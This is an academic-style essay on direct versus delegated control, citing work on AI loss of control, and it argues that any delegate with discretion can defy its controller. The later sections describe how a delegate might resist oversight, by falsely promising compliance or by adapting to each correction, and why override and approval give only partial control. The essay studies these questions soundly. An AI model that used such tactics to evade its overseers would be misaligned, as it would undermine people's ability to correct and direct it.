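# Direct control, control through a delegate, and how a delegate can resist or escape

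## What control is and what delegation hands over

In delegated control, a person or an organisation controls something by having someone or something else act. An employer directs staff, a client instructs a lawyer, and a shepherd sends out a dog. In direct control, people act on the thing themselves, as a driver does at the wheel. Delegation lets a person get far more done than they could alone, but it leaves some of the choices to a delegate who may not choose as they would have. Lawyers call this arrangement agency, and economists call it the principal-agent relation. Philosophers have recently returned to it because machines now do work that people used to give to other people.

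A passenger gets into the back of a car and asks the chauffeur to drive to the railway station, and the chauffeur does. The passenger never touches the pedals and may not know how to drive, but most people would say the passenger decided where the car went. Whether that counts as controlling the car depends on what control is.

### Causing and controlling

The passenger caused the trip, since the car would have stayed at the kerb without the request. But causing something is different from controlling it, as Dennett (2019) argues in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. A bullet follows a ballistic trajectory. The shooter picks the target, allows for the wind and pulls the trigger, but can't correct the bullet's path if the target then steps aside. With a guided missile, the operator or an onboard computer keeps correcting the path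 until impact by comparing the missile's heading with the target's position and moving the fins to reduce the difference.

The missile, unlike the bullet, has feedback, which is information about the effects of an action that returns to the controller and lets it correct the next action. A household thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off, which keeps the room near 20°C despite the weather. The controller must be able both to receive information and to act on it. A camera on the bullet would show the shooter how the shot was going wrong, but the shooter still could not change its course.

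A passenger who names the station and falls asleep can no longer correct the car's course, much as a shooter cannot correct a bullet after firing it. A passenger who stays awake, sees the turning go by and calls out "left here" has feedback, though the channel is slow and works only while the chauffeur acts on what the passenger says. Unlike the bullet, the car can still be corrected while the passenger sleeps, because the chauffeur keeps steering according to their own judgement of what the passenger would want.

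In a poster on the concept, Kearns proposes an account of control that doesn't require feedback. On this account, an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that the agent's wants and intentions cause it, in a non-deviant way, and make it probable. The tightrope walker's intention to cross causes the crossing and makes it likely. "Non-deviant" excludes accidents. If an eager passenger shouts, and the startled chauffeur swerves onto the station road, the passenger's wish has caused the right turn without controlling it. A marksman who almost never misses does control where the bullet lands, even without feedback, which seems reasonable for a still target in still air. The two views differ when something unforeseen happens between the act and the result, and most delegated tasks last long enough for that to happen.

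### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control because much of the writing on how people might lose it to artificial intelligence never does. The definition is meant to fit a school teacher or a political party as well as a power station. It proposes that a person or body has control if they can choose goals that are realistically within reach but wouldn't come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so "at the station before nine" covers arrivals at 8.40 and 8.41, by any route. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because a win is possible but no one can reliably bring it about.

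Chin and colleagues deliberately define control without specifying what the controller controls. They distinguish the *entity*, which sets the goal, from the *system*, which the entity uses to reach it. A system may contain other entities with their own goals. The passenger's system includes the chauffeur, the car and the tram that stops round the corner. If the chauffeur falls ill but the tram would still get to the station by nine, the passenger is in control of reaching the station without controlling a car.

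They also give the idea a simple formal shape. Let *f* be a function that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" when *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably bring it about:

$$f : \{\text{all goals}\} \times \{\text{all systems}\} \rightarrow \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. This does not imply that it is in control of a different goal *h*, even if *h* is a sub-goal of *g*. In the paper's example, a delivery company can ensure that its drivers deliver their parcels in the allotted time, but how a driver handles the truck or takes the packages out is up to the driver. So the question of whether the passenger controls "the car" is badly put, because the passenger may well control where it ends up but has almost no control over which lane it is in.

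Being in control takes four things, according to Chin and colleagues, and someone driving alone meets them almost without noticing. The driver must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. If a closed bridge makes it impossible to catch the 9.05 train, the driver can aim for the 9.35 instead. The driver also needs a working *control loop* of sensing, deciding and intervening. For example, the driver sees that the car is drifting, decides to correct it, turns the wheel slightly, and then watches the road to see the effect. Deciding well requires a model of how the surroundings will respond. A driver who has never driven on ice may notice a skid in time but brake hard, which makes it worse.

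A loop does not give control if its responses are too few or too weak. In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby named this requirement *requisite variety*, meaning that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it meets. Brakes that hold on a dry road but fail on a wet hill lack requisite variety. So does a driver who looks up once a minute, because variety depends on the timing of responses as well as their strength. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A fast car with a limiter set at 90 km/h has only the variety of a slow car when overtaking.

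Their remaining condition is that sub-goals serve the goal above them. Two goals are aligned if acting on one helps achieve the other, misaligned if it puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if it does neither. The lone driver has little trouble meeting this condition, because keeping to the lane and holding a steady speed are the driver's own sub-goals, and the driver can drop either at will.

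When a chauffeur drives, the passenger still sets the destination, but there are now two control loops, one inside the other. The chauffeur runs the inner loop, controlling the car from moment to moment with hands and feet. The passenger runs the outer one, watching through a side window, and can only make requests, promise a tip, or get out at the next red light. Alignment also becomes a problem, because the passenger cannot change what the chauffeur wants, and a chauffeur paid by the hour has a reason to take a longer route. Companies have the same problem with their drivers, and Chin and colleagues describe how they handle it indirectly, through constraints and through incentives such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target. The driver's goals need to fit the company's only where the two overlap, so it doesn't matter to the company if a truck driver spends the evenings learning the guitar.

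Chin and colleagues leave the question of how reliable control must be to whoever sets the goal and to the context. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher set a stricter standard in a 1969 article that Winning calls important and underappreciated (*The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, 2019). Rescher defines positive control as the power to guarantee a result and negative control as the power to prevent one. He counts anything that only makes a result more or less likely as influence, such as the effect of vitamin pills on whether a person catches a cold. In his example, a reservoir has an outlet pipe with two shut-off valves along it and one person at each. Either person can stop the flow alone, but it takes both to guarantee it.

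A passenger and a chauffeur have much the same control over whether the passenger arrives by this car. The passenger can get out, the chauffeur can decline to drive, and arriving takes both of them. In Rescher's terms, the passenger has full negative control, which is the power to prevent the outcome, but only a share of the positive control, which is the power to assure it. Read strictly, this standard is too severe, because tyres burst and roads flood, so even a driver alone in the car cannot assure an arrival. Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control, partly because some power has to be left to others. Reliability is the better test for anything done through other people. But Rescher's distinction is still useful, because someone who delegates can keep the power to prevent a result while losing most of the power to assure it.

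### Having some of the control and lacking the rest

The discussion so far has treated control over a given goal as something one either has or lacks. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, breaks it up further. After using a chauffeur to show that control can be more or less direct, Nyholm lists five respects in which a person can have more or less control over a thing:

1. whether it tracks the person's values, wishes or instructions;
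2. whether the person understands it, and in how much detail;
3. whether the person can monitor it;
4. whether the person can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily;
5. whether the person can change it, update it or stop it.

The sleeping passenger with a dependable chauffeur does very well on the first dimension and has nothing on the third. A nervous visitor to a strange city monitors every turn but has hardly any understanding of the route, and so cannot tell a short cut from a mistake. The manager of a car-hire firm, tracking the car remotely, can call the driver back to the garage at once but cannot steer. The mechanic who serviced the car may understand it better than all of them but has no say in where it goes. Nyholm remarks that different people may hold different dimensions of control, and that a person has maximum control only when they hold all of them in full.

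Even then, the control has to be robust, by which Nyholm means that it survives a change of circumstances. A skilled driver can control the car in rain and when tired, while a less skilled one may manage it only on a clear day and when alert. The passenger's control lasts only while the chauffeur is awake, willing and within earshot.

Nyholm doesn't say how to combine the five, and they are plainly not interchangeable. A bus that runs past the station perfectly tracks the wishes of a passenger going there, but the passenger has no control over the route, because the bus would go the same way if the passenger wanted to go to the zoo. Tracking counts towards control only if the thing would have gone elsewhere had the person wanted something else, which requires the power to intervene or at least to instruct.

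### Task, discretion and authority

Delegation involves a *controller*, the person or body that wants a certain result, and a *delegate*, a person, group, animal or machine that acts on the controller's behalf. The controller gives the delegate a task, some discretion in doing it, and the authority to do it in the controller's name or with the controller's property.

A controller can delegate a task in more than one way. In a forum post on the concept of control, the pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2022) calls it criterial delegation when the controller sets a criterion, such as "Avoid the motorway when there are roadworks", and the delegate applies it in directing other things. In goal delegation, the criterion is an outcome, such as being at the station by nine, and the delegate works out the rest. Control can also pass through several delegates in turn, as when a general gives orders to a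 commander, who gives orders to privates.

*Discretion* is the range of choices left to the delegate at the moment of acting. A passenger who asks to go to the station leaves the chauffeur to choose the route, the speed, which gaps in the traffic to take, and how to respond to a cyclist who wobbles. The passenger could have settled some of these choices in advance, but many depend on events that nobody could foresee. More discretion gives the delegate more ways to cope with the unexpected, which is requisite variety again, but also more ways to do something the controller would not have chosen. Chin and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, and remark that a delivery company rarely wants its drivers to have unlimited discretion. Rules that keep drivers from acting against the company's wishes also limit how they can respond to a blocked road.

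A delegate needs a task, the authority to do it, and some discretion over how to do it. A thief who happens to drive the owner's car to the garage where the owner wanted it has done the task and used discretion, but isn't a delegate because the owner gave no authority. A friend who borrows the car for the weekend has authority and discretion but no task. A chauffeur whose passenger dictated every movement of the wheel and pedals would have no discretion, and would only be transmitting the passenger's control to the car.

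The delegate's authority to act comes from the controller, who usually keeps a higher authority, the right to direct the delegate. This right is easy to confuse with control, which is the power to get the result. A military definition that Chin and colleagues quote equates the two, making control "the authority exercised by a commander" over part of the activities of subordinates. Suppose an officer with a valid commission gives a platoon a lawful order to advance, and the soldiers stay where they are despite their duty to obey. The officer is still in control under the military definition, but not under the definition by goals, because the platoon has not moved and the officer has no means of moving it. The definition by goals is preferable if the question is whether things will happen as the controller wants.

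A person can also have control without being formally in charge. If the same soldiers would follow an experienced sergeant anywhere, the sergeant controls the platoon, even though the officer is formally in command. A hijacker holding a gun to the chauffeur's neck controls where the car goes but has no authority over anyone.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, the philosopher Miller (2025) ties right and power more closely together. In Miller's account, someone with institutional authority over another person has morally and institutionally legitimate *power* over that person with respect to some range of tasks. That describes an army in working order. Soldiers who recognise an officer's right to command mostly obey, so the right produces much of the power. An officer whom nobody obeys still has the right but has lost the power, and Miller's definition has no separate term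 for that condition.

Miller distinguishes institutional authority from causal control and argues that only causal control applies to robots. Being under authority means having duties, many of them moral, and a robot cannot recognise a duty or act for its sake. Miller limits this claim to existing robots. If it is right, the owner of a robot can give it a task and leave it some choice of means, but cannot count on the sense of obligation that makes a soldier or a chauffeur follow an instruction when nobody is there to enforce it. The owner must rely instead on how the robot is built and programmed, and on any means of intervening while it runs.

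## Direct control, indirect control and control given away

The owner of a robot can steer it by remote control, or give it a task and let it find its own way. Most people would call steering the more direct form of control. Nyholm illustrates the difference with examples about cars and self-control. The driver of an ordinary car controls its direction by turning the steering wheel, while someone with a chauffeur controls it less directly, by asking the chauffeur to go left or right. Similarly, people can normally raise an arm just by deciding to, but they can't end a bad mood that way. Someone who knows that jazz, a run in the forest or a cup of hot chocolate usually helps can try to control the mood indirectly, for example by putting on a record.

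The chauffeur and the jazz both come between a decision and its result, but in different ways. When jazz improves a mood, it does so because of how music affects the listener, and the record plays the same notes whatever the listener hoped for. The chauffeur turns left because they understand the request and are willing to follow it. Nyholm specifies a chauffeur who is "willing and able" to follow instructions. Ability matters in the jazz example too, since the record player has to work, but willingness does not, because a record cannot refuse to play.

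Indirect control includes control through a process and control through another agent, and a single request can involve both. For example, someone who feels low and asks a friend to put on cheerful music relies on the friend to choose the record and on the music to improve their mood.

### Three meanings of "direct"

"Direct" is no clearer. It could mean that there is no intermediate step between the decision and the result, that there is no other agent in between, or that no other agent makes a choice in between. The table applies each meaning to five cases.

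| Case | No intermediate step | No other agent | No other agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power steering | Not direct | Direct | Direct |
| Thermostat | Not direct | Depends on what counts as an agent | Direct |
| Ridden horse | Not direct | Not direct | Direct only where the horse simply responds |
| Chauffeur who knows the destination and picks the route | Not direct | Not direct | Not direct |
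| Chauffeur who obeys every word | Not direct | Not direct | Almost direct, but the chauffeur could stop obeying |

If direct control allows no intermediate step, hardly any control is direct. Even in a car without power steering, the driver's movement passes through a column and rods before the wheels turn. At most, people directly control some of their thoughts and some movements of their own bodies. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" for what a person does without doing something else first. A person moves a stone by pushing against it, and pushes by moving an arm, but does not normally move the arm by doing anything else. *Action and aberration* points out that raising an arm, though usually a basic action, is not basic when someone lifts her left arm with her right.

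Basic action is the limiting case of direct control, but it doesn't distinguish the driver from the passenger. The driver moves their hands and the passenger moves their lips, and each movement starts a chain of events that ends with the car turning left. The two cases differ in what happens later in the chain.

Suppose instead that control is direct as long as no other agent comes between the controller and the thing controlled. The driver's control is then direct and the passenger's is not, as one would expect, but the thermostat is harder to classify. Nyholm reports that a standard computer-science textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts in pursuit of goals. The textbook's simplest agents only react in predetermined ways to particular stimuli. A thermostat seems to qualify, in which case a householder who turns the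 dial is controlling the heating through another agent. Philosophers tend to require more of an agent. Whether the householder's control is direct would then depend on a dispute about the word "agent" that has little to do with the heating.

Ruling out other agents also separates cases that belong together. Nyholm repeats the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger tells it to stop on a motorway, it may stop at once and cause a major crash. A chauffeur who obeyed as literally would cause the same crash. In both cases the passenger's order determines what the car does, and whether a person or a microphone receives it hardly affects the passenger's control.

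The important question is who chooses an action, who may not be the one performing it. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, make this distinction for how animals and machines gather information. When a person operates a robot from a distance or specifies its path in advance, the person chooses the movements and the robot performs them. In one experiment they cite, people told shapes apart by touch better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter chose. In another experiment, people following a maze by touch did worse when they chose their own way than when they followed a prescribed one. Choosing the movements can therefore itself improve or worsen performance, regardless of who moves the hand.

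When asking how a delegate can resist, it is best to call control "direct" only when no other agent makes a choice between the controller's decision and the result. A process that makes no choices can fail, but it cannot resist the controller. By this definition, a person operating a robot from a distance has direct control, although Tummala and Hartmann call this "delegated sensing" because the robot does the work. In their example of what they describe as shared control, a person picks a place to inspect and a drone works out the movements to get there. That is closer to delegation as the word is used here.

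Direct control in this sense isn't necessarily good control. Tummala and Hartmann note that an operator who can see what a robot is gripping, but has no information about contact forces or slip, is less able to adjust the next movement. The operator makes every choice but may still drop the object. Di Nucci (2014) says in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct control is not in itself a reason to fear machines.

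Some cases fall between direct and indirect control. A rider who reins a horse to the left on open ground gets a left turn almost as reliably as a driver does, but at a fence the horse may stop. The rider can have nearly direct control of the direction while leaving the horse to place each hoof. A chauffeur who obeys every word only transmits the passenger's control, but can still choose to stop obeying, a choice the passenger never had to grant. The passenger's control would be fully direct only if the chauffeur responded as automatically as the steering gear.

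Machines that plan are harder to classify, because "choice" is an imprecise word. A householder who sets the dial to 20°C has settled what the thermostat will do at any temperature, but a passenger who gives a self-driving car a destination has not settled which streets it will take, even if a program fixes its response to every traffic report. For the passenger, the car makes a choice in the sense that matters here, because it selects one of several routes the passenger left open, possibly one the passenger would have rejected. The car doesn't need a mind or a will to do this.

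Under this definition, control can be both direct and indirect. Indirect control is control through any intermediate step, so the jazz listener's control over the mood is indirect, but it is also direct because nobody else chooses anything. This overlap does no harm as long as direct control is contrasted with delegated control, in which the intermediate step is a delegate's choice.

### How philosophers of belief use the words

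Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, also speak of direct and indirect control, but they mean something else. They ask whether people can believe things at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) follows a classification that the philosopher William Alston published in 1988, with four kinds of control:

- *Basic voluntary control* is the power to do something just by deciding to, such as bringing a pink elephant to mind.
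- *Non-basic immediate control* also takes a single voluntary act, but the world has to cooperate. A person can turn on a light at once if the electricity is flowing.
- *Long-range control* works through a project that a person pursues over time and in between other things, such as learning an instrument or training for a marathon.
- *Indirect influence* need not involve any intention to change a particular belief. Someone who spends time with relatives of different political views may gradually come to share some of them.

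Someone holding a book has non-basic immediate control over their belief about the first word on page 3, because they can turn to the page and read it. Alston calls this control direct. Many later writers call it indirect, because it takes more than an act of will, and reserve "direct" for basic voluntary control. *Deciding to Believe Redux* uses this narrower sense when it argues against the thesis that people could, even in principle, acquire a belief with the same control they have over basic actions.

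None of Alston's four kinds of control requires another agent. In an example from an introductory article, also called *Doxastic voluntarism*, a person with no musical training has indirect control over whether they will play a melody on the violin, and the intermediate steps are that person's own actions. The epistemologists' distinction depends on what a person must do, and how favourable circumstances must be, before the result comes about. A householder who flicks a switch and one who asks a butler to turn on the lights may wait equally long for light, but only the second leaves a choice to another person.

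### Delegating and ceding

A controller who delegates control keeps some power to direct, correct or dismiss the delegate, while one who cedes control keeps no power to correct how it is used or to take it back. For example, someone who lends a friend a car for an errand has delegated control of it, and can still phone to change the plan or demand the car back. If they give the friend the car instead, they have ceded control. They can still phone, but they have no more power over the car than any other acquaintance.

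People can lose control without choosing to cede it. If a friend borrows a car, takes it abroad and stops answering the phone, the lender still has a right to the car but may have no way to get it back.

In everyday talk, "handing over control" can mean either delegating control or giving it away. Nyholm uses the phrase when discussing the first death of a pedestrian in a collision with an experimental self-driving car, in 2018, and says that when we hand over control we lose it "by giving it away". But the car had a safety driver, which only makes sense if its testers meant to keep some power to intervene. Nyholm judges that the driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the accident. The arrangement looked like delegated control, but in the accident it worked much more like control given away.

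Giving up control of something does not necessarily mean losing control of the goal it served. For example, a passenger whose chauffeur falls ill may still reach their destination by tram. Chin and colleagues apply this idea to AI by asking how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling AI systems.

### A logic of handing over control

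*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, by the computer scientists van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014), introduces a formal logic for studying how agents' powers change when one gives control to another. The logic makes the difference between delegating and ceding clearer. It describes a world with a fixed set of agents and a fixed set of variables. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can set it to true or false.

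Let *L* be the variable "the car turns left", and suppose it belongs to the car's owner, *o*. The logic writes $\Diamond_o L$ for "*o* can set their variables so that *L* is true, if nobody else changes anything". Having control of *L* takes more than being able to make it true. The owner must also be able to make it false:

$$\text{controls}(o, L) \;\leftrightarrow\; \Diamond_o L \wedge \Diamond_o \neg L$$

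The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". It follows that nobody controls "the car turns left or it does not", because it is true whatever anyone does. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from their definition of control for a similar reason.

Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power to set a variable *first-order control*. *Second-order control* is power over who has that power, and an agent exercises it by passing a variable on. They write $o \leadsto_L c$ for "*o* gives control of *L* to *c*", where *c* can be the chauffeur. The owner can do this only while *L* belongs to the owner, and the transfer leaves the value of *L* unchanged. If *L* is false when the owner passes it on, the car goes straight on until the chauffeur sets *L* to true. The result of the transfer is:

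$$\langle o \leadsto_L c \rangle\,\big(\text{controls}(c, L) \wedge \neg\,\text{controls}(o, L)\big)$$

The owner can give *L* to the chauffeur, and then the chauffeur, rather than the owner, controls whether the car turns left.

The owner can no longer take *L* back. That would require the transfer $c \leadsto_L o$, which only the chauffeur can make, because *L* now belongs to the chauffeur. The chauffeur can return it, keep it or pass it to a stranger. In this version of the logic, the same agent always holds the power to set a variable and the power to give it away, so the owner loses both at once. By the definitions above, the owner has ceded control of the turn.

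Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that people in human societies sometimes let someone make a choice on their behalf without wanting that person to pass the power to somebody else. They therefore sketch an extension with two separate lists, one of who may set each variable and one of who may reassign it. Suppose the owner is the one who may reassign *L*. If the owner assigns *L* to the chauffeur, the chauffeur can turn the car but can't let anyone else do so. The owner no longer needs to hold *L* to reassign it, so the owner can also take it back from the chauffeur. The extension is meant to stop delegates from passing power on, but it also lets the controller recall that power, which is one form of delegated control.

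In that extension, the list of who may reassign what never changes, so the owner can't choose to give up the power of recall. Van der Hoek and colleagues suggest adding levels, each determining who can transfer control at the level below. An owner could then let a hire firm decide who drives, but would need a power one level higher to replace the firm. Giving that power away would again be ceding control.

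A controller can also keep some control by handing over only part of what it has. In one of the paper's examples, a server deals with two clients, each with its own variable. The server's goal is that the two variables are never both true, and the clients' goal is that at least one is true. A dispatcher would face a similar problem with two lorry drivers and a bridge that can carry only one lorry. The server always holds one variable while a client holds the other, so the server can prevent both from being true by keeping the one it holds false, whatever that client does. When the clients take turns, the server passes one variable to the first client, and the second client then passes the other back.

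That exchange works only if the second client does its part. In the paper's program, the server gives up its variable before it receives the other one, so it briefly holds neither. If the client then kept its variable, the server would have no power to prevent anything. This can't happen in the program because the client's transfer is written in as the next step. With people, the dispatcher would have to trust the driver or find a way to make the driver comply.

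The logic can show which powers an agent has after a series of transfers. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that a computer can check such claims, and that adding transfers doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class. But the logic leaves out much of what goes on between a controller and a delegate. Its agents have no wants, and the symbol $\Diamond$ describes only what they can do, so a chauffeur who always does as the owner asks and one who never does have exactly the same description. Since each variable has a single holder, two people can't share a steering wheel, although van der Hoek and colleagues mention work by Gerbrandy that allows for partial and shared control. People mostly direct their chauffeurs by instruction, which the logic can't represent. An owner with the power of recall can take *L* back and set it, but can't say "left" and leave the chauffeur to turn the wheel.

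An earlier logic by Norman and Reed (2002), which van der Hoek and colleagues discuss for comparison, comes closer to this. Roughly speaking, its agents delegate responsibility instead of transferring control. It writes $S_i A$ for "agent *i* sees to it that *A*", and one of its axioms is:

$$S_i S_j A \rightarrow S_i A$$

If the passenger sees to it that the chauffeur sees to it that the car turns left, then the passenger sees to it that the car turns left. This axiom fits the common view that the passenger decides where the car goes. In the basic transfer logic, by contrast, an owner who passes on *L* no longer has any control over the turn. The axiom applies only if the passenger gets the chauffeur to turn. If the passenger says "left" and the chauffeur understands but drives straight on, the passenger has neither seen to the turn nor given away control of it.

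## The argument that delegation makes defiance possible

A chauffeur who hears and understands "left" but drives straight on is defying the passenger. *Defiance*, or *resistance*, is a departure from what the controller wanted that the delegate makes or keeps up although it knows the controller wants otherwise. A chauffeur who mishears the word and drives straight on has departed from the instruction without resisting it. A short argument seems to show that resistance is possible wherever there is delegation:

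1. To delegate is to leave the delegate some choice at the moment of acting.
2. Whoever has a choice can make it against the controller's will.
3. The controller can correct a choice only after it has begun to take effect.

It follows that for some stretch of the action the result depends on the delegate, who can use that stretch to defy the controller.

When the passenger says "left" at a junction, the chauffeur either turns the wheel or doesn't. The passenger can't object until the car has started to miss the turning, so for a second or two the car's direction depends on the chauffeur. The argument claims only that defiance is possible, but each premise still needs some revision.

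### A delegate with no discretion

A controller can try to leave the delegate no choice. An officer might order soldiers to fire only on command. If a delegate must by definition have discretion, these soldiers are tools rather than delegates, and premise 1 is true but doesn't cover them. Yet any of them could refuse to fire, just as the chauffeur who obeys every word could stop obeying. Premise 1 should therefore count the choices a controller can't take away as well as those the controller grants.

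Turning a person into a tool takes more than a threat. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines someone who intends that he and another person go for a walk, and who plans to twist the other's arm and force him along. The walk then doesn't depend on any intention of the victim's. But a chauffeur with a hijacker's gun at his neck turns the wheel because he decides to, and he could decide to crash the car instead.

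Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, considers a boss or commanding officer whose subordinate will do whatever they are told. The boss can then decide for both of them what the subordinate does. This power may seem to have the same effect as force, but it lasts only as long as the subordinate goes on obeying, so the subordinate is a tool only if they are unable to stop obeying.

### Being able, being disposed and being likely to defy

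A delegate that has a choice still can't defy its controller if the controller would accept every option. If a dispatcher tells a driver to take either the coast road or the valley road, the dispatcher can't complain when the driver takes the coast road. The driver can still defy the dispatcher by staying in the depot, and most human delegates can also refuse to act. A machine may not have that option. For example, if a program can only choose which of two identical lifts to send to the fifth floor, nobody waiting there would object to either choice.

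To defy the controller, the delegate must also know what the controller wants. A self-driving car that picks a route the passenger would have rejected has departed from the passenger's wishes, but it has defied them only if it contains some representation of those wishes and takes that route anyway.

A harder case for premise 2 is a delegate whose character rules out disobedience. Suppose a chauffeur has driven the same family for thirty years, has never ignored an instruction and would be ashamed to. The claim that this chauffeur "can" drive past the station could mean three things. Someone is *able* to do something if they have the skill and opportunity and nothing outside them prevents it. They are *disposed* to do it if they tend to do it when the occasion arises. They are *likely* to do it if, given everything about them and the situation, they will probably do it this time. The loyal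 chauffeur is able to drive past the station but is neither disposed nor likely to. A resentful chauffeur who badly needs the job may be able and disposed to defy the passenger, but unlikely to do so until the last day of the contract.

Bratman gives an example of someone who is disposed to thwart others but lacks the ability. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue, and a Stranger walks alongside them at the same pace without bumping into them. The Stranger would like to thwart their progress and is looking for ways to do it, but he knows the limits of his powers and doesn't expect to succeed. To anyone watching, he looks like any other pedestrian. A delegate's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of loyalty if it has never had a chance to behave badly.

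The loyal chauffeur has had thousands of chances, which is much better evidence. Whether such loyalty removes the ability to disobey depends on what it means to be able to do something. On one view, a person can do something if they would succeed if they chose to do it. The chauffeur can disobey in this sense, since the car would go past the station if the chauffeur kept driving. On a stricter view, the person must also be able to bring themselves to make the choice. If the chauffeur's character truly rules out that choice, then on this view the chauffeur cannot disobey, and premise 2 is false in this case.

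The argument holds whichever view is right, because it requires only that nothing outside the delegate prevents defiance. Even on the stricter view, the passenger relies on the chauffeur's character, which the passenger knows only from past conduct and which illness, debt or a quarrel might change. A passenger with such a chauffeur is very safe, but because of the chauffeur's character rather than any power the passenger holds.

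### Correcting a choice before it takes effect

A controller can sometimes use *prior restraint*, which means removing options before the delegate can choose them, as when a delivery company limits the speed of its vans. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the company is removing a choice rather than correcting one. The argument still applies to the choices the driver has left, such as whether to sell the parcels, and the company can only remove options it has thought of.

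Prior approval is an exception to premise 3. An employer may have a clerk draft letters but read each one personally before signing it. The clerk chooses the words, but the employer can strike out any of them before they have any effect outside the office.

However, approval gives the employer only what Rescher calls negative control. The employer can stop a bad letter but can't ensure that the clerk writes a good one. A clerk who wants to frustrate the employer can write slowly, write nothing, or leave out a fact that would have changed the employer's mind. An employer who checked closely enough to catch every omission would save little or no work by delegating.

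Instant override raises a similar problem. A sound engineer can mute a speaker's microphone so quickly that the audience hears only a syllable of an unwanted remark. The engineer has to detect the remark before muting it, so even the fastest override comes after the remark has begun to take effect, but that effect may be too small to matter. Yet the engineer can't make the speaker give the speech. To do more than stop a delegate, the controller has to replace it, either by taking over, which is direct control, or by using another delegate, to which the same argument applies.

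Premise 3 should therefore say that a controller who hasn't approved a choice in advance can correct it only after it has begun to take effect. Whether the correction comes in time depends on the task. Neither approval nor override can compel a delegate to act, so a delegate under either can still refuse.

### A skid and an opponent

Things also go wrong when nobody has delegated anything. A driver's hand cramps on the wheel, the car skids on ice, or the driver stops at a bakery after resolving not to. In each case, something happens that the driver didn't want and, for a while, hasn't corrected. If the argument shows only that things can go wrong before anyone puts them right, it applies equally to direct control. Delegation may well make some of these failures rarer, as when an experienced chauffeur skids less often than the passenger would.

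This objection is right about reliability, and the argument does not imply that delegated control is less reliable than direct control. The two differ in what happens when the controller tries to correct a problem. How a car slides on ice depends on its speed, its tyres and the angle of its wheels, but not on what the driver is trying to achieve, so a driver who learns the right correction can use it again on the next icy road. A chauffeur who is determined to go elsewhere can watch what the passenger does and respond to it. The chauffeur can turn up the radio when the passenger repeats "left" more loudly, or falsely promise to turn at the next junction when the passenger starts to phone the hire firm.

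Suppose a car park has two exits and its attendant can close only one barrier at a time. If an empty car rolls towards either exit, the attendant can stop it by closing the barrier there. If a thief is driving, the thief can turn round when one barrier closes and leave by the other exit. The same equipment is enough to stop the empty car but not the thief.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let *c* be the controller's correction, *d* the disturbance, *F*(*c*, *d*) the result of the two together, and *G* the set of results the controller would accept. If the disturbance doesn't respond to the correction, and the controller can see what it is in time, the controller needs only this:

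$$\forall d\; \exists c : F(c, d) \in G$$

For every disturbance there is some correction that works. Against an opponent who sees the correction and then chooses how to respond, the controller needs something stronger:

$$\exists c\; \forall d : F(c, d) \in G$$

The stronger condition requires a single correction that works whatever the opponent does. The attendant meets only the weaker condition, but would meet both if a second barrier could close at the same time. The order of moves also matters. If the thief had to commit to an exit before the attendant chose a barrier, the thief would be no harder to stop than the rolling car.

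Something can adapt to a correction without being an agent. Bacteria, for example, can evolve resistance to an antibiotic without knowing what the doctor wants. A delegate can also be defiant without adapting, like a chauffeur who parks and refuses to drive. So the reply to the objection is limited to what a delegate can do. Delegation brings in someone who may oppose the controller's corrections, which the ice can't do.

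Weakness of will is the objector's best case, because people can defeat their own plans. Someone who hides biscuits to stop themselves eating them, for example, still knows where to find them. Velleman describes a person who wants to go for a walk but is too lethargic to leave their armchair. The person therefore announces, "I'm going out for a walk", and may then get up to avoid having spoken falsely. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, gives a more drastic example, in which someone hires a thug to beat them up if they miss an appointment. Such people treat their later selves rather like unreliable delegates, and Roth thinks that relying on such measures compromises a person's agency.

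Still, the driver who stops at the bakery chose both the resolution and the bun. The driver has direct control and has used it in two incompatible ways, though over a long enough period this closely resembles delegation.

### Intending what someone else will do

A controller who knows that a delegate could defy them still has to make plans. For example, a passenger who buys a ticket for the 9.05 train before getting into the car is counting on the chauffeur to reach the station in time. Philosophers have debated whether people can intend things that depend on someone else's free choice. They have mostly discussed equal partners, such as two people lifting a sofa, but the question also arises when a controller relies on a delegate.

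Velleman holds that an intention settles a question that is up to the person. It settles the question in fact, by causing the action, and in the person's mind, by representing the action as going to happen. A goal doesn't settle the question in either way. An academic can aim for both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship for the same year, knowing that she can't have both, and let the institutions decide, but she can't rationally plan on both. She probably can't intend, in this strict sense, to get either one, because that isn't up to her, although she can intend to try.

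Suppose one of the two people at the sofa intends that both of them will lift it. He can't settle what both will do and still leave it up to his partner whether to help. Velleman complains that when each partner has such an intention, they need "more discretion than there is to go around". By the same reasoning, a passenger can aim to reach the station and can intend to ask the chauffeur to drive there, but can't intend that the chauffeur will freely do so.

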